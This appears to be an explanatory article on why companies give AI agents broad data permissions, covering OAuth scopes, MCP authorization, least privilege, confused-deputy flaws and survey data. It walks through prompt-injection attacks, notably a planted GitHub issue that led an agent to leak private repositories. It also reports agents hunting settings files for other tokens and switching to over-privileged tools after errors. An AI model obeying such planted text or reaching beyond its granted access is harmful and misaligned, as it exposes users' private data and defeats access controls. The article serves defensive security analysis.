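# Why organisations give AI agents broad data access, and what it costs in security

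## How an AI agent gets access to company data

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to pursue a goal. Unlike a chatbot that only answers general questions, an agent that answers customers, fixes code or writes up a sales account needs access to the company's mailbox, code repository or customer database, and sometimes needs to change what is there. The supply of tools for this has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agent permissions, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

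Every such connection carries permissions. A permission is one allowed operation on one resource, such as reading a folder or writing to a code repository. It is excess if the agent's current task doesn't require it. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber-security agencies from five countries tell organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access". They add that organisations often grant permissions too broadly when they design these systems.

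### From the request to the database

Suppose Dana, an account manager, asks her company's agent to "prepare the renewal brief for this customer". To write a decent brief, the agent has to read her recent mail with the customer, the contract and a few related files, and the customer's entry in the sales database. It then saves the brief as a new document.

The program that runs the agent, usually called the host, sends Dana's sentence to the model along with descriptions of the available tools. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it produces a structured request that names a tool and its arguments (search mail, this customer, last twelve months). The host carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. This repeats until the brief is finished.

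A connector, the software that links an agent to a data source or application, sits between the host and the mail system. The host has to present the connector with a credential, a secret or token that lets the agent use its permissions. In business software this is often an OAuth token, which lets one service act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. A credential's scope is the set of permissions attached to it.

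Many connectors follow an open standard whose rules on permissions appear in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Under MCP, to use the usual abbreviation, Dana's request could meet four checks:

1. At consent. When the host first contacts the connector without a token, the connector refuses and should name the scopes it requires. A separate service, the authorization server, asks Dana to approve them and issues the token.
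2. In the host. The company can add a rule here that blocks certain tool calls before they leave, such as mail to outside addresses. Nothing in MCP's authorization rules supplies one.
3. At the connector. On every request the connector must confirm that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this connector and no other. It also compares the token's scope with the operation.
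4. In the mail, document or customer system, which applies its own rules on who may open which record.

The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the connector to a bouncer. The authorization server establishes who the caller is and what authority it has, and the connector decides whether to allow each call.

MCP makes authorization optional, and a connector that runs on the user's own machine takes its credentials from that machine's environment. If the connector's first refusal doesn't specify scopes, the host requests every scope on the connector's published list, so the breadth of the token depends on how carefully someone drew up that list. When a token proves too narrow in the middle of a task, the host requests a new one that combines the old and new scopes. This step only adds permissions, never removes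 them. It can also interrupt the person who has to approve the request, which is a factor in choosing a GitHub token for a coding assistant.

None of these standard checks compares the record with the renewal brief, which is a larger gap. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope that permits sending email doesn't specify the recipient or the task. They also describe a trade-off in where to put a check. A check in the host, near the model, has the most information about Dana's request, but a tool call that takes another route bypasses it. A check in the mail system is hard to bypass but may have no information except a valid token.

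### Whose permissions the agent uses

The mail system's answer depends on whose account stands behind the credential, and companies have three usual arrangements.

Under delegated access, the agent acts with a human user's permissions. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* defines the resulting access as the overlap between what the user may do and what the application may do, so a narrow approval can give the agent much less access than the user has. The alternative is to give the application permissions in its own right. In Microsoft's example, an application that holds Files.Read.All as a delegated permission can read the files that the signed-in user can open, whereas one that holds Files.Read.All in its own right can read any file in the organisation.

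A shared service account belongs to no single person. Several programs use it, often through one long-lived key, which is convenient because the same key works for every user and every tool. But the account needs enough permissions for the most demanding job anyone runs through it, so Dana's modest request runs with permissions meant for other work. Anyone who has the key can use the account, because the database cannot tell the intended agent from a thief.

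An agent identity is an account that belongs to the agent alone, with its own permissions and log entries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent one, with separate keys or certificates. Some products give agents separate identities but not separate credentials. According to Microsoft, an agent identity in Entra, its system for managing company accounts, holds no credentials of its own, and a template called a blueprint obtains tokens for it. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) says that anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials may gain control over every agent made from it.

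These arrangements can be combined. An agent with its own identity can also act for Dana, in which case, according to the security company Red Canary, it gets only the access that both its own permissions and her roles allow. According to Entradiff, a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, an access policy aimed at an agent identity does not cover traffic in which the agent acts on behalf of a user, so administrators have to target the policy at the user.

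The access arrangement determines what an investigator later finds in the logs. The log entries below are invented and assume the agent has just opened the customer's record.

| Arrangement | Whose permissions apply | Entry in the customer database's log | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated access | Dana's, within what she approved | "Dana read customer 4471", perhaps with the application's name | Whether Dana asked for this record, and without the application's name, whether an agent was involved |
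| Shared service account | The account's, the same for everyone | "svc-sales read customer 4471" | Which person and which program |
| Agent identity, acting alone | The agent's own | "renewal-agent read customer 4471" | Whose request set the agent off |

The mail and document systems would write similar entries in their own logs, and someone would have to match up all three logs by time. The missing person in the last row is a problem in shipping products too. Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for running agents, and concluded that every call can be traced to the agent's role but not to the human behind the request. Suppliers have started to improve the records. Microsoft documents sign-in and audit logs that cover operations an agent identity starts or performs, and Petri's *Microsoft Entra Gets New Logging Tools for Agent and Service Monitoring* describes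 a filter that picks out the agents' sign-ins. A sign-in record doesn't list what the agent then read, so that information has to come from the mail, document and customer systems.

### Least privilege and blast radius

The standard rule for how much access to give is called least privilege, and it is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial in the Proceedings of the IEEE, lists it as one of eight design principles. It says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this mainly because it limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege, because fewer programs held it.

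Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, requires a system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. MCP follows this rule well by inspecting the token on every request, but relying on the consent Dana gave in January, which nobody has reviewed since, falls well short of it.

Blast radius is everything someone could read, change or destroy if one account, credential or agent failed or fell into the wrong hands. This table uses invented figures to make least privilege easier to discuss. They are based on a case in which Dana approved every scope the agent asked for and the shared account covers the whole company.

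| | The brief needs | Dana's delegated token reaches | The shared account reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail messages | 40 | 30,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Documents | 6 | 12,000 | 900,000 |
| Customer records | 14 | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| Total records to read | 60 | 50,000 | 7,000,000 |
| Kinds of write operation | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The brief requires only one kind of write operation, creating a document. Dana's token and the shared account both allow nine: sending and deleting mail; creating, editing, deleting and sharing documents; and creating, editing and deleting customer records. The shared account allows these operations on everyone's mail and files. Dana's token reaches about 830 times as many records as the task requires (50,000 divided by 60), and the shared account reaches nearly 117,000 times as many.

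The read permissions determine how much data could leak. Two of the write permissions, sending mail and sharing documents, are also routes for exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of an organisation. The agent needs neither to finish the brief. Counting records is a crude measure of the blast radius because some records are much more valuable than others. One old message containing a password may give access to another system, which would make the true blast radius larger than any figure in the table.

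### Why an agent differs from an ordinary integration

Companies were linking their systems long before AI agents. A nightly job that copies invoices into the accounting system also has a credential, which is often too broad. But the job runs the same program every night, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can read the code and remove any permissions it never uses.

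*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why least privilege breaks down for agents. There is no fixed program to analyse, and the right permissions are unknown until someone states the task. In the paper's example, a developer tells a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. Under least privilege, the agent could access only that issue and its comment box within the developer's session. When the developer then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change, because a summary needs no write access.

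Even a clear task can change as the agent works. While reading Dana's mail, the agent may come across a disputed invoice that a good brief would mention, so it looks for the invoice in a folder nobody had thought of. The Agentic AI Foundation describes this as normal for agents, whose tasks may cross several systems and require more privileges as new information turns up. For a routine job like the renewal brief, a company could probably still list in advance what the agent needs. This gets harder as the work becomes more open-ended, and open-ended work is a large part of why companies buy agents. According to Surapani and colleagues, developers are tempted to hand over a broad set of tools and credentials at the start because an agent's value lies in its flexibility.

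### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Something the agent read led it to the invoice, and hostile text can direct it in the same way. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, one of the customer's emails could include a line telling any AI assistant to collect the prices that other customers pay and send them to an outside address. If the model treats the line as part of its task, and the token permits sending mail, the agent exfiltrates the prices with Dana's authority.

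Banning all outside instructions would not work, because agents depend on them. A tool's documentation, for example, is meant to change an agent's behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues propose identifying harmful instructions by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but they concede that current agents lack good ways to establish the source. Developers can also train models to give outside text less weight, which lowers the rate of successful attacks. But an attacker who can keep trying may still get past even a defence that works 99 times in 100.

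Security engineers call the underlying fault the "confused deputy" problem, a name that comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Hardy (1988) describes the accident in *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler, which is a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

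The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for each file. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Dana's agent is in a similar position because it holds her token while reading a stranger's email. If the email tricks the agent into sending a message, the mail system sends it because the token is valid.

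Surapani and colleagues note that, unlike in the older cases, an agent's decision is probabilistic and the request arrives buried in a document or email instead of as an explicit command. The authority may also have already passed through several programs. These differences don't make the attack easier to detect afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because a trusted account took every action they record.

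What the attacker gains depends mostly on what the agent can do at that moment, and hardly at all on how clever the attacker's text is. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a calendar assistant asked to summarise a user's meetings for the week. One invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address. In their design the assistant can only read that week's calendar, so it can neither look up the salary nor send the email, even if no filter recognises the invitation as an attack. Dana's agent could get the same protection from a task-scoped credential, which is short-lived and carries only the permissions the brief needs.

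## A coding assistant on GitHub: why the broad permission wins

GitHub, where many companies keep their source code, already lets developers create an access token limited to reading a single repository (one project's files and their history). *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses the example of a coding assistant to explain why people tend to grant much broader access.

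In their example, a developer connects the assistant through GitHub's own MCP server and asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository. Issues are bug reports and requests, and anyone can post one in a public repository. This task requires two read-only tools on that repository. But the developer has logged in with a classic personal access token, the older of GitHub's two kinds, and the token has the "repo" scope. That scope gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 with write access, and covers every repository the developer can reach.

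Later in the paper the developer has 50 repositories, 48 of them private. Forty tools in 50 repositories make 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and 800 of those can change something. The summary needs two. (The true total is probably a bit lower, since some tools may not act on a repository at all.)

Developers can easily end up with this token. In its setup instructions for the server, GitHub advises people to grant only the permissions they need, but the first entry under "Minimum scopes" is "repo". GitHub does offer finer control over the tools themselves. Developers can now pick tools one at a time, and there is also a read-only mode. Until December 2025, a developer who wanted only two common tools, one for reading files and one for reading proposed changes, had to load 27 (GitHub, 2025).

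These settings shorten the list of tools the server offers, but the token keeps its full scope. That matters if the agent can also run commands on the developer's machine, where the token may be stored in a settings file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 article about the company's coding agent, describes a case adapted from an internal incident log in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and settings files for other tokens.

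### How a planted issue leaked private data

The attack in the example comes from *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a report by two researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich. They set up a GitHub account with a public repository, which held a simple Pacman game, and several private ones with personal projects. They connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, running Claude 4 Opus. Then they posted an issue in the public repository, as any stranger could, and put instructions for an agent in it.

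The rest took one ordinary request:

1. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository.
2. The agent reads the planted issue and follows its text as an instruction.
3. It reads the private repositories, which the token allows.
4. It opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository and puts the private information there, where anyone can read it.

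The pull request revealed details of the private repositories, along with the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Invariant Labs stressed that GitHub's server code had no flaw to fix. This was another case of the confused deputy problem, because a stranger's text steered a program that held the user's authority.

It was also a May 2025 demonstration on test repositories, and newer models resist this kind of attack better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, of 72 planted-instruction scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three newer Claude models when an automatic checker reviewed their actions. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own checker on. Anthropic commissioned the test and was promoting its checker.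 The testers had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks tuned against a current one might succeed more often.

A token that could only read the Pacman repository would have stopped the theft even with the 2025 model. The agent would still have read the planted issue and might still have obeyed it, but GitHub would have refused both the read in step 3 and the write in step 4, and either refusal would have been enough. A token with write access to only the Pacman repository would also have protected the private data, so the limit on repositories mattered more here than the limit on writing.

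GitHub's other defences fit this case less well. GitHub (2025) acknowledged in August that public issues can carry instructions that trick agents, and it added a scan for secrets such as credentials in tool calls involving public repositories, but a salary isn't a credential. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* also describes a "lockdown" mode that shows the agent only public content written by people who can change the repository. This would have hidden the planted issue, but it would also hide every bug report from an outsider, and a maintainer who asks for a summary of the issues usually wants those reports.

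### The next task needs more

The read-only token works well until the developer's next request, which is to fix a failing build and requires write access. The task after that may involve another repository. A single token that covers all three tasks would need read and write access to at least two repositories, although the first task only required reading from one.

The developer finds this out when calls fail. According to GitHub (2026), the server hides tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover. With a fine-grained token (the newer kind, which can be limited to a single repository), the server shows every tool, and GitHub rejects calls the token doesn't allow. So the agent plans to use a tool, tries it and gets an error, and the developer has to change the token. When people connect through OAuth to the server GitHub hosts, the server can request a missing scope at that point. That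 is quicker, but someone still has to be there to respond.

A security team can't easily set permissions in advance, because the right ones depend on the task, as with the GitLab comment and summary. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with agent skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. In one of its examples, a skill for analysing repositories sends its report to an outside address even if the user only wanted a local summary.

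Wu and colleagues therefore generated plausible tasks for each skill and checked whether it did anything unauthorised or unnecessary for the task. Of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, 6,590 did, nearly one in ten. Some of the developers may have been malicious, but Wu and colleagues also expect well-meaning developers to cause the same problem by writing instructions too broadly.

### Permissions inherited from people and defaults

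A developer collects access to repositories over years of joining projects, and a delegated token can pass all of it to an agent at once. Nobody chose the 50 repositories in the example for the agent. The news site heise online, in *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, attributed the Pacman leak to the server's use of the user's account, which let the agent see private information.

People hold far more access than they use. The first figure Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite to show this comes from Microsoft's 2023 *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which drew on more than 500 risk assessments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, *Just 1% of Cloud Permissions Are Actively Used*, people and programs used 1% of the permissions they had. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put the figure at 2%, based on 2023 data on 209 million identities in its customers' clouds.

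Both numbers are old, and neither is about AI agents. Microsoft was also selling a product for managing permissions at the time. Some unused permissions may still be necessary, because people hold them for emergencies. But even if the real share of permissions used were ten times higher, most access would go unused. Unused access is often harmless with a human employee, since people rarely look through systems they have no reason to open, but an agent with the same access will look through them if a planted instruction tells it to.

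Default settings explain the most striking of the four figures. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test new code. They found that 99.8% were over-privileged, with permission to write to the repository as well as read it.

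Nearly half a million workflows had write access, but hardly any of their developers had chosen it. GitHub gave every workflow write access unless its developer added a line to restrict it, and only about 900 workflows had that line. The sample was also limited to repositories whose workflows changed the repository or called GitHub's interfaces, so some of the workflows presumably did need write access. The 99.8% is better evidence of how rarely people change a default than of how much access they would choose.

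Later events support that reading. GitHub (2023) called its default too permissive and switched new enterprises and new independent organisations to read-only in February 2023, but left existing ones unchanged. Four months later, GitHub (2023) said a significant number of workflows still had write access they didn't need because of default settings. Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, found that among the same 18,938 workflows, the share with no stated permissions fell only from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024. This is also older data about ordinary scripts, but a broad token for a coding assistant will probably last just as long if nobody has a reason to revisit it.

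### Approving without reading

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the victim of the Pacman attack would have had a chance to stop it. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that careful checking avoids the attack, but the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow".

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite Anthropic's statement that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. The March 2026 article gives this figure in one sentence, without a sample size or time period. In August 2026 Anthropic put the rate at 97%. Neither rate proves that users are careless, because most prompts are about harmless commands that a careful person would also approve. Anthropic's better evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they do object when there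 is something worth reading.

In an experiment, Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is close to the 3% rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general.

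The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been sloppier than a developer protecting real code. Anthropic also published the result to argue for replacing prompts with its automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic's data on real use also support the result, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

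This is a problem for narrow tokens that rely on a person to widen them, because each extension requires another prompt. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa expect users to approve broad increases so that they can get on with their work. After a few weeks of such approvals, the narrow token may be as broad as the classic one.

### Agents that choose the stronger tool

The developer could keep the classic token and trust the assistant to use only the access it needs. The last of the four figures measures how well that works. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks in June 2026. Each task came with three weaker and three stronger tools, any of which could do the job. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. A weaker tool uses the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications, while a stronger one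 writes directly to the database.

By design, the weaker tools in the test could also fail with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool within five turns, before trying all the weaker ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

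So the figure mostly reflects what agents do when something goes wrong. GPT-5.2 picked a stronger tool first in only 5 tasks, but it moved to one in 13 tasks after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun of all the tasks on eight models in October 2026, in which the rate of stronger-tool use ranged from 1.5% to 63.4%. The three smallest models were also tested on a version without errors, and the rates for two Qwen models fell from 56.6% to 8.1% and from 63.4% to 6.1%.

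The headline measure is also lenient because it doesn't count an agent that tries all three weaker tools once and then takes a stronger one, even though every weaker tool would have worked on a second attempt. Kimi K2.5 scored 18% on this measure but used a stronger tool in 87.3% of tasks. Telling the models to prefer the least privilege and labelling each tool with its power helped a good deal, but even the best result, from Qwen3.5-397B, was only 51.1% of tasks finished without a stronger tool, up from 18.8%.

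Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most restrained model in both studies, and in the rerun it completed only 19.9% of the tasks under the ordinary instructions. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A security team would be happy with that, but a developer who wanted the job done might well switch to a less restrained model. Neither study covers newer models such as Claude Opus 5, so the exact rates have probably changed, but a narrow token takes the stronger tool away whatever the model would have chosen.

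### Who pays for the delay and who pays for the leak

A narrow token inconveniences the developer immediately. A leak may never happen, and if it does, most of the loss falls on other people. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how far this can separate the developer's interest from the company's.

A developer's assistant does 1,000 tasks a year. With a narrow token, 200 of them need a permission the token lacks, and adding it takes six minutes each time. That is 20 hours a year, worth $2,000 at $100 an hour. With either token, there is a 0.5% chance each year that a planted instruction leads to a serious leak. The leak costs $1,000,000 with the broad token and $50,000 with the narrow one, because the narrow token gives the agent access to less. The developer bears all of the lost time as late work, and 2% of the cost of any leak through lost weekends and awkward meetings.

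| Expected cost per developer per year | Broad token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent extending permissions | $0 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss from a leak | $5,000 | $250 |
| Total for everyone affected | $5,000 | $2,250 |
| The developer's own part | $100 | $2,005 |

The narrow token saves $2,750 overall but costs the developer an extra $1,905, so it is rational for the developer to choose the broad token, even though it is worse for everybody together.

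In the general case, *F* is the yearly cost of the delays, *p* is the chance of a leak, *D* is the damage the narrow token prevents if a leak happens, and *s* is the developer's share of that damage. The narrow token is better overall when *F* is less than *pD*, but better for the developer only when *F* is less than *spD*. Here *pD* is 0.005 × $950,000 = $4,750, and *spD* is $95. If the delays cost between $95 and $4,750 a year, the narrow token is better overall but worse for the developer. That range is equivalent to 57 minutes to just over 47 hours of working time.

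This gap is too wide to close by making narrow tokens a bit more convenient. If each extension took 36 seconds instead of six minutes, the delays would still cost $200 a year, and the developer would still be better off with the broad token. Developers won't learn from experience to choose differently either, because each would cause a serious leak only about once in 200 years. A company with 200 such developers should still expect about one a year.

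### When the broad token is the right choice

It would be a mistake to read all this as a story about lazy developers. People buy a general-purpose agent for work they can't list in advance. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa accept that useful agents need authority that can change, and they propose lending it for short periods at a rising price instead of fixing it once. Even Invariant Labs, in its report on the Pacman attack, complained that token permissions are often too rigid and limit what an agent can do. (It was recommending its own runtime product as the alternative.)

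Delays also cost much more when nobody is there to deal with them. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. If its token had lacked one permission it needed, the agent might have stopped at 10:15. In the invented example, if ten of the 200 extensions came up at night and each lost three hours of work on top of the six minutes, the cost of delays would rise to $5,000 a year. That is more than the $4,750 the narrow token saves, so the company should prefer the broad one as well.

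The same happens if leaks are rare enough. With delays back at $2,000, the two tokens cost the same overall when the yearly chance of a leak is about 1 in 475. Someone who believes the best results for newer models could reasonably estimate a lower chance, while someone who expects attackers to adapt, or whose agent reads hundreds of strangers' issues a week, could estimate a much higher one. Test results don't settle the question because they measure the success rate per attack, and the yearly risk also depends on how many attacks the agent meets.

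Like the developer, a company that counts only its own losses can wrongly choose the broad token. Suppose customers whose data leaks bear 60% of the damage. The narrow token then saves the company 40% of $4,750, or $1,900 a year, but costs it $2,000 in delays.

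## Adoption pressure, official advice and company practice

Real companies may not compare the cost of delays with the cost of a leak, as the invented company in that calculation did, because the people who approve AI are often under pressure to say yes. Sapio Research surveyed 3,700 business and IT decision-makers for TrendAI, the AI security arm of Trend Micro, and 67% had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. According to Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), one in seven called the concerns "extreme" but said that competition and internal demand had overridden them.

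This is decent evidence of pressure to adopt AI, but weak evidence about the permissions agents get. The question covered all kinds of AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of chatbots rather than agents. Respondents could also feel pressured without having a target to meet. There is little documentation of how many executives set formal targets for AI use, or of anyone widening an agent's permissions to meet one.

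The link between adoption pressure and broad access is still plausible. In an SC Media opinion piece, one of the people behind a survey for the access-control vendor Teleport writes that broad privileges are easier when a team wants to ship fast. Only 21% of the 3,235 IT and business leaders Deloitte surveyed in 24 countries said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. By contrast, Okta's *Survey* (2026) concludes from the answers of 150 respondents that companies won't automate at the expense of security. Okta sells identity management, so it has an interest in telling software makers that weak security loses them customers.

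### Who approves an agent

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that chief information or technology officers approve agent deployments at 54.5% of respondents' companies, and heads of security at 15.8%.

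That doesn't prove that security teams hear about agents late, since a chief information officer may consult them before signing. In the same survey, 67.8% said a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment. EMA treats this as a sign that governance starts late. It could also mean the reviews work, since they are meant to stop some deployments.

The evidence is better for agents and tools that bypass approval. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 52% of 492 office workers admitted using an AI tool for work without explicit approval from IT or security. Of those, 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts, 78% said their team considered it normal, and 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult. Only 6% didn't know they needed approval.

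The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals for Token Security, another vendor. In the survey, 82% reported finding at least one previously unknown AI agent in the past year. The Alliance announced that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents", but the finding is less alarming than that, since the respondents now know about the agents they found. Still, whoever set up those agents chose their permissions without the security team.

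### Vendor defaults and old permissions

GitHub's workflow scripts still provide the clearest evidence on defaults. For agents, there are examples, such as the "repo" scope on GitHub's setup page, but no good count of such defaults. Some agents also come with software a company already has. In the Token Security survey, 40% of respondents named online business software with built-in automation as a place where unknown agents commonly appear.

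*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports another survey that came close to measuring the effect of defaults. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals for Aembit, which sells access management for agents. Asked how an agent's access is typically determined, 25% of respondents chose predefined rules or automation logic, 23% the permissions of the person making the request, and only 18% the agent's own permissions. Another 11% chose a shared account, 4% said nobody explicitly limits the access, and 16% didn't know. The reported answers don't include the vendor's default setting, although some of the "predefined rules" may be vendor defaults.

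There is better data on old permissions. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* examined 2.4 million users of business applications over 90 days and found that they used 4% of the capabilities they held. Oso sells authorization software, but the figure comes from production data, not a questionnaire. It somewhat understates what users need, because 90 days can miss a job done once a year. It is close to Microsoft's older figures for cloud accounts. Agents can inherit this unused access, and 52% of Baron's respondents said theirs sometimes or often inherit access meant for a human or another system.

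Agents also leave old permissions behind. Companies in the EMA survey had discontinued or indefinitely paused 30% of their agent pilots, and had never properly cleaned up many of them, even though these pilots held credentials and production access (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). It is unclear how many of those credentials still work. In the Token Security survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring an agent.

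### What five governments advise

Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies' Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* calls "Careful adoption of agentic AI services" the first coordinated guidance from several governments on agent security. Six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote the guidance. The US National Security Agency, or NSA (2026), dated its announcement 30 April 2026, while the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2026), announced the release on 1 May, the date most accounts use. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published a later web version, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on 21 July. It changes the advice to adopt agents "with security in mind" to "cautiously", but keeps the main rules.

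Under the first of these two rules, an organisation should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The second is much stricter because the organisation should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", however narrow their permissions are.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five classes and illustrate each with invented scenarios:

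1. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires, or when someone steals its identity. A calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings is a simple example.
2. Design and configuration risks come from how a company sets the system up. In one scenario, a customer-support agent relies on permissions that the company checked only at start-up. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component uses those stale approvals, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
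3. Behaviour risks cover agents that do something nobody intended. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
4. Structural risks come from connecting many agents and tools. One agent invents an answer, the next treats it as fact, and a malicious tool can spread instructions the same way.
5. Accountability risks appear afterwards. If several agents had a part in approving a wrong payment, it may be hard to work out which one caused the error.

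These classes overlap, and excess permission makes most of them worse. In the main scenario for behaviour risks, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has write access to the whole file system. The insider had no right to delete them, so this is another confused deputy problem, this time exploited by an employee rather than a stranger. An agent that could write only to the folders it updates could not have deleted the logs.

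The agencies therefore advise giving each agent the minimum access for its task, through credentials that expire when the job ends. A central service should check every request as it happens rather than rely on earlier approvals. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. A person should approve actions that are costly or hard to undo. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are, because an agent that made this decision could exempt itself. Companies should start with little access and add more only as testing supports it. They should also consider whether they need an agent at all, because simplifying or dropping a repetitive process may be safer than automating it.

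Some of this advice is hard to reconcile with the second rule. If agents may do only low-risk work, it's odd to recommend special credentials for their "high-impact" actions. The agencies also acknowledge in their introduction that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defence. The most likely explanation is in their conclusion, where they tell organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and put containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. On that reading, the rule is for organisations starting out, and the rest of the document is for those already using agents for riskier work.

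About seven weeks later, on 22 June, the same alliance, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (2026), said that attackers already use AI to move faster and that "Defenders must do the same". They recommended AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, monitoring unusual behaviour and responding to incidents. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) lists the statement's practical steps, which include limiting unnecessary access and regularly reviewing permissions.

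The alliance hadn't dropped its advice on access. But a tool that watches for unusual behaviour has to read records of staff and system activity, and responding to an attack can mean shutting down accounts. Few companies would call this work low-risk or non-sensitive. A company can partly reconcile the two documents by letting a security agent read logs but not change them, as the May guidance recommends, and having a person decide whether to shut down an account. This works less well against faster attacks, and speed was the main argument of the June statement.

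### What companies say they do

The EMA survey for Cequence offers the most direct comparison of company practice with the official advice. 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said their agents received least-privilege access for a specific task. SecureWorld reports that another 38.1% gave agents broad standing access with periodic reviews, and 7.9% gave broad access with few or no reviews. Nearly 11% gave an agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, and almost 9% had no consistent process.

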